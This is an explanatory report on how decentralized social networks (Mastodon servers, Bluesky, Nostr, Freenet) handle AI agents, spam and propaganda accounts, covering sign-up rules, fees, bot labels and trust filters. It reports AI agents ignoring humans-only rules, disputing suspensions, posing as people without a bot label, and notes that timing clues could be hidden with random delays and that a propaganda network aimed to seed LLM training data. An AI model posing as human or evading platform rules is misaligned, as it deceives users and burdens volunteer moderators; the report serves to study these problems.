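On 30 August 2026, Szell reported that attempted sign-ups at datasci.social had risen by more than 1,000 percent and announced a new rule, "Only human users". He expected the bots to ignore the rule but wanted the position to be explicit.

A rise of that size makes it harder to refuse the right applicants, even if the agents' applications are no more convincing than before. Suppose a server used to receive one application a week from an agent and its moderator spotted nine out of ten, so that an agent got in about once every ten weeks. With eleven such applications a week, the moderator would have to spot more than 99 percent of them to keep to the same rate. When an application is only two sentences long, the easiest way to catch more agents is to refuse every doubtful applicant, and these will include people who write awkwardly or in a second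 language.

A server could instead admit applicants it is unsure about and check their first few posts. This would have caught the account that aphyr approved, which began advertising within hours. It avoids wrongly rejecting real people, but someone still has to check the posts.

### How Toot Wales changed its terms

Toot Wales (toot.wales) let Andy post in March without asking any questions. On 7 September its administrator, jaz, complained of being "rules-lawyered" by the agent that appealed its suspension. The policy it cited prohibited copying content from elsewhere, automated hashtag posts and some kinds of cross-posting.

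The agent may well have been right that it had done none of these things. Those rules describe an older kind of bot that automatically reposts material from another site or posts to a hashtag. An agent that writes its own posts can annoy people without doing either. The post does not give the reason for the suspension, so outsiders can't tell whether the appeal had merit. But a list of forbidden activities gives an agent more to argue about than a rule on who may have an account.

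By 16 September the server had new terms requiring AI agents to pay $100 for account processing and $10 for each email to the staff, and to name a human owner who took responsibility for them. Arkady read the terms only after signing up, and because of them asked the staff to delete its account. It apologized, said it had never posted anything, and offered to do whatever else was needed. jaz wrote that Arkady still owed $110, for the account and one email, and that the next step would be to remind agents to read the policy before signing up. He had heard that some agents had access to money and hoped to recover part of the cost of dealing with them, but he did not report that any agent had paid.

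Arkady was about as cooperative as an agent could be, but the staff still had to read an email and delete an account. Arkady's operator could have avoided this by making the agent check a server's rules before registering.

Later that day stux copied the idea at mstdn.social. He replaced the ban that agents had been ignoring with a charge of €100 per account and €10 per email, which would double for any agent that ignored the new rule. He hoped to recover some of the "massive costs" agents had caused.

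### What each policy needs to work

| Policy | Example | What the administrator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | datasci.social, mastodon.social | A way to tell agents from people |
| Labelled bots | Servers that require Mastodon's bot label | A way to notice agents without the label |
| Named owner | Toot Wales | A way to check that the owner exists and accepts responsibility |
| Fee | Toot Wales, mstdn.social | Payment in advance, or somebody to bill |

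A humans-only rule is easy to write but hard to check. The researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) cautioned that the meaning of "human-only" matters, because automation spares moderators from seeing some very disturbing material. He also described Black online communities that had asked people to submit photos of their skin or apply to take part as allies. Reviewing the applications took much time and energy. A small server that required proof of humanity would face similar work and would also have to store sensitive information about its members.

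Requiring a label is less demanding for everyone. Honest agents can stay, so they have a reason to identify themselves, and readers who dislike agents can avoid them. But the wandering.shop moderator had seen labelled agents behave like spammers, so servers that accept labelled agents still need ordinary conduct rules.

If an agent gives its owner's real name, the administrator has someone to complain to, who may be able to change the agent's instructions. An agent could give a false name, and administrators can't easily check, although several groups have proposed technical proof of who owns an agent. If a company hosts the agent, the person who started it may not control everything it does, so it helps to ask for the company's name too.

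A fee could be effective if the server collected it before opening the account. A new iLands agent, for example, could not have paid $100 out of its starting tokens. The fee would also discourage ordinary spammers. The cryptocurrency spammer of 2023 claimed to earn two cents a message, and at that rate an account would have to send 5,000 messages to recover the fee. But Arkady was able to register before paying, and a server that bills afterward can do little to an agent that doesn't pay except close its account. It also can't stop a stranger from sending an email that costs $10 to process. In practice, these fees serve mainly as a warning to agents that read the rules. Arkady heeded the warning, but one agent is very little evidence that others would.

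### Why a user's block does not help the administrator

Blocking an agent hides it from the user, but the work of reviewing agents happens where users can't see it. An agent applying to join has no active account to block, and moderators have already suspended an agent's account by the time it appeals. Emails to a help line don't pass through Mastodon. jaz would have received the same appeal and the same email even if every user of Toot Wales had blocked the agent that appealed.

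When users block or mute an account on another server, they can spare that server's moderators reports about rules the server never adopted. In November, Toot Wales staff (2026) reminded users that people on other servers do not have to follow the Toot Wales code of conduct. If a post broke only that code, users were to block or mute the account instead of reporting it to its server.

If fifty people block a real spammer but nobody reports it, the administrator of the spammer's server may not learn of the problem, and the spammer can go on to bother others. This is why the moderator at wandering.shop asked for reports as well as blocks.

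### The "Boom Protocol" registrations

Administrators called the bulk registrations of September 2026 "Boom Protocol" spam, after BoomProtocolProbe, a name connected with the accounts. This case is separate from Arkady's because nobody has publicly established who created the accounts or whether a language model was involved.

On 11 September, IFTAS referred only to an unidentified "actor", and an administrator it quoted asked what was wrong with "this person". By October, its front page listed the episode under "GenAI Agentic bulk account creation", without giving evidence for the label. The administrator of the Italian server mastodon.uno, posting as amministratore (2026), also blamed AI bots for an attack that month, which may have been part of the same campaign. The accounts had enough in common for simple filters to catch many of them, at least for a while. That similarity is more typical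 of an ordinary script than of applications written separately for each server.

How quickly the attack got past each countermeasure does not settle the question either, since a person can rewrite a script in an evening. Usenet's NewsAgent also went through several versions. IFTAS suspected that the attacker might be reading administrators' public posts, so it asked administrators to exchange details through private groups and email. One administrator had a fix that took about two minutes to install but gave it only to people who asked privately.

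Keeping a defence secret probably makes it useful for longer, but it also favours administrators who already know each other. A volunteer running a server alone may be the last to hear of a fix. IFTAS did not keep everything private either, since it reprinted one administrator's filter in full on the page that carried its warning.

Many servers already required approval for new accounts, which Mastodon administrators had been advising each other to do since about 2024. Spiegel (2026), a Japanese blogger who runs a personal server, explained that approval stops false accounts from posting, but their applications make the genuine ones hard to find. If 60 false applications and two genuine ones arrive each day, an administrator who takes three days off returns to 186 applications, six of them from people. Those six people may give up before anyone reads their applications. Spiegel avoided the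 problem by accepting no new users, which is easy on a personal server but doesn't work for administrators who want their servers to grow.

On 14 September, the moderator at wandering.shop wrote that sign-up spam was affecting other servers but not theirs, and credited its approval requirement for new accounts. The spammers may have preferred servers where they could post at once, or they may not have reached wandering.shop yet.

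Mastodon's developers warned in September that a fix would probably require deep changes to the sign-up process and might stop existing apps from registering people. The fix they announced on 26 November was less disruptive. Mastodon (2026) deprecated a way for apps to create accounts directly, meaning that developers should stop using it. Few apps had ever used it, but attackers had recently abused it. Version 5.0, then close to release, lets apps send new users through the server's normal authorization process instead.

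This hardly inconveniences real users. But it will take time to have much effect, since administrators have to install the new version and those who have abandoned their servers never will. It also won't stop an agent that can fill in the ordinary web form.

### Scoring new accounts

Fediponics is a tool meant to do some of the reviewing. Its makers describe it as a service that scores each new sign-up, catches bots before they post, and shares warnings between servers (quoted in Downes, 2026). In September, testers could already have it suspend accounts that matched chosen keywords. The makers demonstrated it on 6 October and said it would focus first on sign-up bots and spammers (Fediponics, 2026).

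A score could help with a long queue by putting the applicants most likely to be human at the top, ahead of the spam. Shared warnings would also let one server act on another's discovery within minutes. But if the tool wrongly marks a person as a bot, several servers might refuse them, as can happen when servers import the same blocklist.

Servers like aphyr's would need to test such a tool with particular care. Research has found that automated moderation often mistakes queer slang and African American English for abuse. A sign-up tool may not make the same errors, but people applying to a leather community will use words that rarely appear in other applications.

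The makers said they had published the scoring software so that administrators could read the code and run it for free. When Downes looked for it on GitHub, it seemed to be gone, which he considered a bad sign. He had not tried the tool because he doesn't run a server. There appear to be no published figures for how many bots it misses or how many people it wrongly flags, and administrators would need both to decide how far to trust a score.

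Even a very accurate score at sign-up would miss spam from accounts that attackers take over later. In October, many compromised accounts on the server TechHub sent spam, and its moderators could not simply ban them all because they belonged to real users.

### What administrators and users want from AI

Administrators who object to agents as members may still accept AI as a moderator's tool, within limits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 administrators and moderators in six countries for *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media*. Most worked on Mastodon servers, and others on services such as PeerTube and Pixelfed. The researchers showed them possible features and hypothetical situations to find out which uses of AI they would accept.

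The interviewees rejected AI that made decisions by itself. They were more interested in software that gathered the background to a case, warned servers about trouble spreading from elsewhere, or eased the strain on moderators. They wanted a person to remain accountable, and to be able to reverse any action and see how the system had reached its result. They also wanted each community to be able to adjust the system, with strict limits on what happened to its data.

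By those standards, a tool that ranks applications for a moderator would be easier to accept than one that suspends accounts automatically. Servers would also need to be careful about sharing warnings, because information about an applicant would reach servers the applicant never contacted. Ranking is also risky because people tend to defer to automated results, even wrong ones, so a tired moderator might approve whatever the software ranked highest.

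Users' views of generative AI were also conditional. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people who used Mastodon, Bluesky or both, six of whom had also moderated or run a server. The interviews covered seven uses of generative AI, from correcting a post's grammar to choosing what appears in a feed. People who objected to AI's environmental impact or its use of others' work did not always reject every use, and some said better conditions would change their minds. They generally wanted to know when AI was involved and to be able to turn it off. Several were more comfortable with AI that shortened or corrected a person's words than with AI that wrote the post.

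None of the seven uses involved an agent opening its own account, and the interviews ended in August, before the September registrations. Some answers are still relevant. One participant feared a future of "LLMs talking to each other", and another said the point of social media was people talking to each other. A bot label would meet the common demand for openness but would not satisfy someone who came to the fediverse to talk to people.

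Both studies relied on small groups of people who had agreed to be interviewed, so they are better evidence of why opinions differ than of how common each one is. IFTAS's annual surveys are much larger. Its *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026) covered 184 fediverse services with more than seven million accounts. According to IFTAS's *The 2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Report Is Here* (2026), there was an average of one moderator for every 3,500 users, and spam had overtaken child sexual abuse material as most teams' main concern.

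IFTAS's 2026 survey drew answers from more than 400 servers, which together held about a third of all known fediverse accounts. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, writes that IFTAS identified automated spam campaigns and generative-AI agents as moderators' main challenges. Respondents still wanted better spam detection most, while disinformation detection rose from seventh place to second. Some of these changes could reflect who answered, since the 2026 survey included more than twice as many servers as the first. The *2026 Social Web Operations Survey* (IFTAS, 2026) was also open to moderators and administrators on any platform, and those having a difficult year may have been especially likely to reply.

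The survey also shows that these servers have little spare capacity. Among those with more than ten accounts, 58 percent had all-volunteer moderation teams. Of the servers that reported their finances, 65 percent lost money every month, and their combined income was €37,000 against €85,000 in costs. In the previous year, 27 percent of respondents had felt close to burnout because of their responsibilities, and another 14 percent had experienced it. The survey does not show how much of this strain came from agents, and moderators were already reporting exhaustion the year before.

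Hof reports that 60 percent of respondents wanted to be able to hand bot and spam defence to a shared service, and 67 percent wanted tools to give trusted people from other servers some moderator access. A shared service could react faster to incidents like the Boom Protocol registrations. Trusted moderators from other servers would be slower, but a person would still make each decision, and an administrator could take three days off without leaving real applicants waiting.

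## Bluesky: labels chosen by users on shared infrastructure

Fediverse administrators do most of the filtering for everyone on their servers. Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter, lets users do some of the filtering themselves. They can subscribe to independent moderation services and decide what to do with the labels those services apply. This comes close to the middleware that Fukuyama proposed. But Bluesky had more than 43 million users by March 2026, and most of them rely on one company, Bluesky Social PBC, to host their accounts, deliver their posts and remove spam.

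### The parts of the AT Protocol

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which divides the work of a social network among several kinds of service. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (Graber, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's goal of having several interchangeable providers for every part of the system, so that users could easily switch.

| Part | What it does | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
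| Personal data server | Holds accounts and their posts, likes and follows | Bluesky, the largest host, and thousands of independent servers |
| Relay | Collects new posts and other records into one public stream | Bluesky, which ran three in one recent study, and anyone else who can afford it |
| Labeler | Attaches labels to posts and accounts | Bluesky, whose labels apply by default, and anyone else |
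| Feed generator | Selects posts for a particular feed | Anyone |
| App view | Indexes the stream and delivers posts and labels to apps | Bluesky and a few independent projects |

A personal data server holds accounts, as a Mastodon server does, but its administrator doesn't normally decide what its users see. People can also move between data servers without losing their posts or followers. The Dutch institute Waag Futurelab moved its account to Eurosky, a European nonprofit host, and explained in *Why we moved our Bluesky data to Eurosky* that it wanted to depend less on Bluesky. It can still use the Bluesky app, where the company's moderation applies.

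In March 2024, the AT Protocol team wrote from its official account, AT Protocol Developers, that relays and similar services would deal with abuse of the network itself, while labelers and apps would make finer decisions about content.

### How a label reaches a reader

Suppose a photographer posts a picture of a wounded soldier. Her data server stores the post, a relay adds it to the public stream, and Bluesky's app view indexes it. Bluesky's moderation service also sends the picture to Hive, an outside company whose software scores images for blood, nudity and other features. If the score for blood is high enough, the service labels the post "graphic-media".

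The label is a separate record that leaves the post unchanged. According to AT Protocol's *Labels*, the label contains the labeler's identity, the address of the post or account, a short value such as "spam", the time and a cryptographic signature. A labeler can withdraw a label by publishing another that cancels it.

When a reader opens the app, it sends a request for posts that lists the labelers whose labels she wants. The app view sends the posts with those labels attached, and the app applies her settings. She can hide graphic pictures from her feeds, show them normally or put a warning over them, which is the default.

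The default settings matter because many people never change them. Bluesky's defaults hide posts labelled as pornography, threats, spam or rudeness, but only put a warning on posts labelled as discriminating against a protected group. Users who think discrimination is worse than rudeness have to change the settings themselves.

### Decisions that users cannot change

A few labels work as commands. If an app lets a labeler remove content, the app view leaves out any post or account that the labeler marks "!takedown", and readers have no setting to override this. Bluesky's own takedowns apply to everyone who uses its app. They cannot erase a post from an independent data server, and an app with its own app view could still show it, but most of the author's readers would no longer see it.

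Bluesky took down about 2.4 million items in 2025, including 2.08 million accounts, according to its transparency report (Bluesky, 2026). Users can appeal, and the company says a person reviews every appeal. In October 2026 it began testing an inbox where users can follow their reports and any penalties against their accounts (Campbell, 2026, *Bluesky now has a dedicated 'moderation inbox'*). The company still makes the final decision (Bluesky, 2025, *Community Guidelines*).

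Bluesky also runs labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil. Each applies to users who connect from that country, and they cannot turn it off. When researchers examined these labelers, only those for Germany (68 labels), Turkey (31) and Brazil (16) had issued any. Most of the labels hid a post or an account, and they probably reflect legal demands more than Bluesky's own preferences.

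Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, Bluesky decided to remove false information about how to vote. It would label premature claims of victory and remove them if official results disproved them, according to *Bluesky will remove false voting information before the November 3 midterms* (Rijo, 2026). Users could not choose a different policy within the Bluesky app.

The company can also make posts harder to find. In October 2025 it began requiring an extra click to see replies that its software judged toxic, spammy, off-topic or in bad faith, unless the reader followed the author. Daily reports of antisocial behaviour fell by about 79 percent. This suggests people saw less abuse, but people may have written just as much, since readers rarely report replies they haven't opened.

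### What Bluesky's own labeler catches

Bluesky publishes its labels as a public stream, so outsiders can inspect them, which they can't do with Gmail's spam decisions. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected all 18.3 million labels that the service applied in 2025 and retrieved the posts behind 10.7 million of them. "Porn" and "sexual" made up about 90 percent of those 10.7 million labels.

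The researchers measured how long after publication each post received its label. They reasoned that a delay of seconds indicated software, while hours or days suggested that a person was involved. They then sampled about 111 posts from each of nine categories and judged for themselves whether each post was harmful under Bluesky's policies.

| Label | Posts retrieved | Default setting | Median delay | Sampled posts judged harmful |
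|---|---|---|---|---|
| porn | 7,360,828 | Hide | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| sexual | 2,243,593 | Warn | 6.2 seconds | 86% |
| graphic-media | 93,788 | Warn | 4.9 seconds | 80% |
| spam | 78,077 | Hide | 1.7 seconds | Not tested |
| rude | 219,712 | Hide | 8.4 days | 51% |
| intolerant | 38,021 | Warn | 13.0 days | 67% |
| threat | 11,640 | Hide | 10.8 days | 89% |

The company's figures support this interpretation. It reported that software applied 95.34 percent of its labels in 2025, while people applied all the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The delays include any time before someone reported the post, so they don't measure how fast the moderators worked. But after eight days, most people who will ever see a rude reply have probably seen it.

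Overall, the researchers agreed with 83.7 percent of the labels in their sample. They sampled each category equally, so rare labels counted as much as common ones. If each category were weighted by its size, agreement would be about 95 percent. The researchers judged replies without seeing the conversation, which partly explains why they agreed with only half the labels for rudeness.

The service failed to label harmful posts far more often than it labelled posts wrongly. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers found 27 that they considered harmful, and Bluesky had labelled only six (22 percent). With so few posts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 41 percent. The service labelled six of the ten harmful posts in categories that software usually handles, and none of the seventeen in categories that depend on people.

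To find out why software missed some pictures, the researchers tested unlabelled images that resembled labelled ones. They used automatic labelling rules that Bluesky had published in 2024, which may have changed since. Hive's software returns scores for 128 features, but the rules used only 16. Of 36 harmful posts that the system had missed, 22 had scores below a fixed threshold, and 14 had high scores only for features that the rules ignored.

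Posts labelled "intolerant" included attacks on transgender people, Muslims, Jews and immigrants, along with insults aimed at political opponents. Many posts labelled "threat" wished death on political leaders, and the company often took such posts down. The "graphic-media" label covered both war deaths in Gaza and Ukraine and stills from horror films. The service applied the "self-harm" label to posts in which people shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest the erasure of slavery's history.

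For posts wrongly labelled as spam, the median time from publication to the label's withdrawal was at least 44 days. Most readers would not have seen those posts in the meantime, since the default setting hides spam.

Human review, the slower part of this system, would handle most abusive text written by an AI agent. Software could catch the agent if it behaved like known spam, for example by posting too quickly. But a moderate number of newly written insults would probably stay up until readers reported them.

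### Independent labelers

Bluesky opened labelling to outsiders on 15 March 2024. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues, 2024) counted 62 accounts that had announced themselves as labelers by 1 May. That count is now more than two years old, and no newer one appears to be public. There also appears to be no good public estimate of how many independent labelers are still active or how many people subscribe to them. Singh and colleagues did not study independent labelers, but noted that their reach is limited because users have to sign up for each one.

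Many labelers have nothing to do with safety. *How to use Bluesky Labellers* (Turner, 2025) lists some that display a user's birthday, favourite programming languages or private school. Others act as filters, such as one that labels screenshots from other social networks so that readers can hide them, and one that warns about accounts that may be bots. A mistake by one of these labelers affects only its subscribers, so labels are a good way to handle matters on which people disagree.

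Independent labelers are less suited to policing a whole network. Bluesky's users published 1.41 billion posts in 2025, about 45 a second, so a volunteer has to rely on software or wait for reports. Users can report a post to any labeler they subscribe to, but somebody has to read the reports. Bluesky itself received almost ten million in 2025. A volunteer labeler that received one percent of that number and spent a minute on each would have needed about four and a half hours every day.

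Like NoCeM's lists on Usenet, independent labels help only the readers who look for them. Even a service that identified every AI agent correctly would not protect the millions of people who had never heard of it. An app could protect them by adopting the service's labels for everyone, but the labels would then become platform-side oversight.

### Rules and labels for AI agents

Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* have no separate rule for AI agents. They ban spam, accounts that deceive people about who runs them, automated harassment and the manipulation of follower counts. Bluesky's developer guidelines are stricter about automation, defining spam to include automated messages, follows, likes and replies that notify a user. Read literally, that definition covers a bot's reply to a user's question, although Bluesky allows openly automated accounts.

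In March 2026 Bluesky introduced a label that automated accounts can apply to themselves, and users can filter accounts that carry it. astral100, an AI agent that studies other agents on the network, called the label a real step forward. Before then, agents could put such labels in their public records, but the Bluesky app did not display them.

Bluesky's bot label, like Mastodon's, lets readers avoid agents without a ban on those that disclose they are automated. But the agent or the person running it has to apply the label, and an operator who wants the agent to pass as a person has a strong reason not to.

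A user called surfdude29 tested this in the spring of 2026 by asking several undisclosed bots to add the label. According to astral100, an account called Askew-AI complied within hours. Promptslinger, which was posting about 142 replies a day, did not comply, nor did an account with more than 5,000 followers that posed as a politically progressive woman.

surfdude29 had found signs of automation in both accounts' public data. Promptslinger often liked a post, followed its author and replied, all within the same second. Its posts also stopped for six hours at the same time every day. The supposed woman tended to post six to ten seconds after the start of a minute, which would fit a program that started on the minute and then waited for a language model to write. A labeler could use such evidence to label an account without its cooperation. But now that the clues are public, an operator could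 hide them by adding random delays.

By May, about 59 percent of the agents that astral100 tracked carried the label. The share among all agents is probably lower, because agents that disclose themselves are easier to find and astral100 did not explain how it found the ones it tracked. The label may even help unlabeled agents go unnoticed, if readers assume that an account without it belongs to a person.

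A label also does not describe how an agent behaves. Curation Lab, a labelled agent, posted formulaic critiques of other people's art every two minutes while its website promoted digital collectibles. Another agent, ComradeClaw, disclosed in its profile that it was a bot but had not applied the label, so filters that relied on the label would have missed it.

Honest agents may also attract more enforcement. Amebo, a labelled bot that answered questions about a conference, lost its account overnight on its first day. Its creator received no explanation, and Bluesky later restored the account. astral100 concluded that the system punishes openness, but one suspension and two unpunished accounts are not enough to establish that. astral100 acknowledged having a stake in the issue, because it carries the label itself and was developing a labeler that would judge agents by their behaviour.

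GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* argues that the European Union's AI Act probably requires labels on agents' activity to be verifiable. Verifiable labels would stop agents from making false claims about who runs them, but would not expose unlabeled agents.

### Fake accounts on an open data server

Others can examine the posts of an agent that hides what it is, but some accounts only give likes. In September 2026 the Dutch organization Post-X Society described more than 100 Bluesky accounts that had never posted but had given out thousands of likes. Its *Like-legers op BlueSky* (2026) explains that the accounts were helping players of the game Wolvesville earn a badge.

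The group then opened a personal data server as a trap, allowing anyone to register. In two months it attracted 223 fake accounts, according to Post-X Society's *BlueSky botnet buster* (2026). Their names followed the pattern of a first name, a few letters and some digits. New registrations rose from about seven a week in early September to 53 a week in November.

The accounts published no posts. They followed an average of about 36 accounts each, for a total of roughly 8,000 follows, and often followed the same ones. These included accounts impersonating an American political commentator and a Texas senator, and a supposed expert in recovering lost cryptocurrency who replied to people who had been hacked. A large following makes such accounts more believable. Post-X Society did not know whether their owners had paid for the followers.

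The 223 accounts on a single server could add at most 223 followers to any one profile, a small part of a large following. Whoever ran the accounts may have been using many other servers too. The group found no sign that a language model was involved, and an ordinary script can register accounts and follow people.

Filters that examine posts cannot catch these 223 accounts, because there is no text to score and no picture to send to Hive. The evidence is in the accounts' names, the timing of their registrations and their pattern of follows. A labeler can mark a whole account, but it has to look for those signs.

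Blocking doesn't help much either. A reader who sees that the fake senator has 3,000 followers never encounters most of those followers, and blocking a few would not correct the number that everyone else sees. Whoever calculates the follower count has to exclude the fake accounts.

By the time Post-X Society published its results, Bluesky had banned 167 of the 223 accounts, or 75 percent. This is strong evidence that the company can act against accounts on servers it doesn't run. But it had not banned the other 56, even though all of them had registered under similar names on one small server. The server's owner could see every account and could have deleted them all on the first day.

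Some silent accounts start posting later. According to astral100, the account posing as a progressive woman spent three months liking posts and following people before it posted anything. A filter that only detects suspicious posts gives such an account time to build a history and an audience.

### Portal Kombat

Portal Kombat, a Russian state-sponsored propaganda network, has used both the fediverse and the AT Protocol. IFTAS began tracking the campaign on Mastodon servers in September 2025. Some accounts impersonated news organizations such as BBC News and Euronews, and many linked to pro-Russian Telegram channels. The accounts also followed an account that operates a bridge, a service that copies posts between networks, so their posts appeared on Bluesky too.

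New accounts usually stayed silent for up to a week, sometimes longer. IFTAS's *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* (2025), which the organization kept updating, recorded 571 accounts by late October 2025 and 2,500 by April 2026. Some administrators did not remove the accounts when IFTAS contacted them, and other servers had no active administrator. IFTAS estimated that about 40 percent of the known accounts were still online and that only about 5 percent of servers had blocked the unmanaged servers where many of the accounts originated. In reply to a reader's question, IFTAS said a decentralized system would respond "not very well" to such attacks.

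The patterns were easier to see on Bluesky, where the public stream showed the matching usernames, schedules and themes in one place. Each Mastodon administrator saw only a few of the accounts. The research group Antibot4Navalny noticed the copied posts on Bluesky and helped IFTAS confirm that the campaign was coordinated.

In November 2026 the network moved its account creation to personal data servers on the AT Protocol. IFTAS warned in *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026) that the network was choosing servers with open registration, some of them probably unmonitored. The network created only a handful of accounts a day on each server, which kept it below limits meant to stop mass account creation. IFTAS advised administrators to require invitation codes, add a CAPTCHA and check for disposable email addresses. IFTAS may also extend its list of abandoned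 Mastodon servers to cover data servers.

According to IFTAS, the accounts are meant to publish thousands of copies of the same post so that pro-Russian material ends up in the training data of large language models. If so, readers can't prevent this by changing their own settings, because a program that collects training data from the public stream will still find the posts they hide. Somebody has to delete the accounts or stop relaying their posts before the program collects them.

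A relay could stop collecting from an abandoned data server, much as a Mastodon server can defederate from another. Such a decision by Bluesky would affect far more people than any administrator's block on the fediverse, so it would be efficient against propaganda but more harmful if it were wrong. In 2025, the company removed 3,619 accounts for suspected influence operations, most of them linked to foreign states. It identified them mainly by connections between accounts and other behaviour rather than by what they wrote.

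### How much control users have

Bluesky users can choose their feeds, change how most labels affect them, subscribe to independent labelers and use other apps. Masnick, who sits on Bluesky's board, pointed out in September 2026 that independent apps and services already let people read Bluesky posts without using the company's own. He contrasted this with X, which had just forced two independent tools for viewing its posts to close.

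But users' choices apply only after the company has removed spam networks, fake accounts and illegal material, which few independent services could do. FediDay's *Safety as Public Infrastructure?* (2026), an announcement for a conference session, noted that critical moderation functions still depended on Bluesky, a company funded by venture capital. The company raised another $100 million in 2025. If it cut its moderation staff to save money, independent labelers could not quickly replace teams that work around the clock.

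Moving to another data server does little to reduce this dependence. If Bluesky bans someone who uses Eurosky, her account and posts still exist, and she can take them to another app. But most of the people she wants to reach will still be using Bluesky's app, where they can't see her posts. A small email provider is in a similar position when Gmail rejects its messages.

In *Bluesky Community Guidelines Input*, Keller, Husovec and Knodel (2025) asked Bluesky to do more of the shared work. They argued that small services could not each respond to legal demands for removal, and proposed that Bluesky offer other developers a collection of posts from which it had removed only material it knew it had legal reason to remove. Developers could then apply their own rules without inheriting Bluesky's views on rudeness or satire. Independent services would depend on Bluesky for legal decisions, but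 they would be cheaper to start and could differ more from one another.

Blacksky has gone furthest towards independence. It began as a feed for Black users on Bluesky, then built its own infrastructure because its community wanted more control over moderation. Rando (2026), in *Blacksky Isn't Just Another Bluesky. Here's the Difference*, writes that it now serves more than three million community members and develops tools for other communities to do the same. That figure does not show how many use Blacksky's own app, where Blacksky's moderators rather than Bluesky's make the final decisions.

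## Nostr and Freenet: filtering left to users

Bluesky can remove an account for everyone who uses its app. Nobody has that power on Nostr or Freenet, so users do much of the filtering themselves. Both networks help them with a web of trust, a filter that shows users only accounts connected to them through people they trust. This works as long as spammers find it hard to win anyone's trust, but AI agents that do useful work or make pleasant company may win it easily.

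### Keys, relays and clients

A programmer known as fiatjaf described Nostr in a 2020 white paper, and Jack Dorsey later gave the project significant funding. Nostr looks much like Twitter, but no server issues accounts. A user's program, called a client, generates a private key, which the user keeps secret, and a matching public key, which serves as the user's identity. Under Nostr's *NIP-01 Basic protocol flow description*, every post carries a signature made with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

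A Nostr client sends each post to several relays, which are servers that store posts and send them to clients on request. Anyone can run a relay. Relays don't pass posts to each other, so a reader sees a post only if their client connects to a relay that has it. Clients come with a default list of relays, which the user can change.

A relay's administrator can delete a post or refuse a key, but only on that relay. The author keeps the same identity and can publish elsewhere. However, Kleppmann and colleagues point out in *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* that two people can communicate only if they share a relay, so it is hard to predict who will see a message.

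Refusing a key does little to stop a spammer, who can generate another in a fraction of a second. Ordinary users who switched keys would lose their followers and reputation, but a spammer usually has neither. Usenet posters evaded killfiles in the same way, by changing their names. An AI agent can also join without filling in a form or waiting for approval. This spares relay administrators the sign-up reviews that burdened fediverse servers in 2026, but it leaves readers to deal with whatever the agent posts.

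### How widely posts spread

*An Empirical Analysis of the Nostr Social Network* (Wei and Tyson, 2024) covers 17.8 million posts collected from 712 relays for the second half of 2023. The average post was on 34.6 relays. The largest relay held 73 percent of all posts, but this does not indicate heavy concentration, because most posts had copies elsewhere. In simulations, more than 90 percent of posts remained available after the loss of the 30 largest relays, and 71 percent after the loss of the 50 relays with the most posts.

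Copying posts across many relays protects advertisers from censorship as well as it protects dissidents. An unwanted post on 35 relays disappears only after all 35 administrators delete it. The copies also use readers' bandwidth, because a client often downloads the same post from several relays. Wei and Tyson estimated that 98.2 percent of retrievals were redundant. Clients that hide spam after downloading it don't save any of that bandwidth.

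The posts came from about 1.56 million keys. Keys are free, so that figure is a poor guide to the number of people, and no reliable public measurement of how much of Nostr's traffic is spam appears to exist. In June 2025 the user Static Drifter (2025) found an account with 128 separate spam reports. Only one relay still seemed to carry its posts. That relay belonged to Damus, which also makes a popular client, and it did not support Nostr's standard for reports.

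### Filtering by who follows whom

Nostr users publish the list of accounts they follow. A client can read the lists of everyone a user follows, work out how closely each stranger is connected to the user, and hide those who are too distant. *Web of Trust*, a guide from OpenSats, a nonprofit that funds Nostr development, lists Amethyst, Damus and Coracle among the clients with such a filter. Two people who use the same relays can therefore see different posts. Ten thousand fake followers don't help a spammer get past the filter if nobody in the reader's circle follows the spammer.

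Someone who follows 100 people, each of whom follows 100 others, has at most 10,100 accounts within two steps. Everyone else starts out hidden, including newcomers with something worth reading. The user inkan raised this objection with MaximumSats, a service that calculates trust scores, and added that some spam might be popular. MaximumSats agreed that a newcomer with no connections was a problem for any score based on the network.

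In March 2026, the web-of-trust filter dealt with a wave of spam on Clawstr, a discussion site for AI agents that runs on Nostr. *clawstr community trust graphs* (2026), a participant's report, says that coordinated accounts flooded several forums within minutes. Agents there replied that no moderation was necessary because anyone using a web of trust would not see the posts, which remained on the relays. This spam was easy to filter because the posts were nearly identical, and a simple duplicate filter would also have caught them. Anyone using neither filter would still have seen the posts.

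### Freenet's trust scores

Ian Clarke created Freenet in 1999 as a network for anonymous publishing that stores files across its participants' computers. The original network is now called Hyphanet, and a newer project by Clarke uses the name Freenet. Hyphanet's users are anonymous and can't be blocked by network address, so the network relies on a program called Web of Trust to control spam.

Each user can give other identities a trust value from −100 to 100. To judge a stranger, the software adds up the values that others have given, and counts the opinions of people close to the user more heavily:

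*score = (t₁ × c₁ + t₂ × c₂ + …) ÷ 100*

Here *t* is the trust value that someone has given the stranger, and *c* is the capacity, or weight, of the person who gave it. Capacity is 40 for someone the user trusts directly, 16 for someone two steps away, then 6, 2 and 1. If Ben is one step from Ana and gives Carla 50, Carla gains 20 points in Ana's software. If Dev is two steps away and gives Carla −75, she loses 12. Her score is then 8, and because it is not negative, Ana's software fetches her posts.

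Ana can override the result by giving Carla a value herself. According to Freenet's description of the program, the software ignores a spammer's content completely, so that content causes no network traffic. This is an advantage over a Nostr client that has to download a post before hiding it.

A newcomer has no score, so other users' software doesn't fetch their posts at first. The newcomer can change this by solving CAPTCHAs that existing users publish. For each solution, the puzzle's publisher gives them a trust value of 0, which is enough for other users' software to start fetching their posts. By 2012 Freenet's developers knew that people could get such puzzles solved cheaply, and AI models can now solve many of them without human help.

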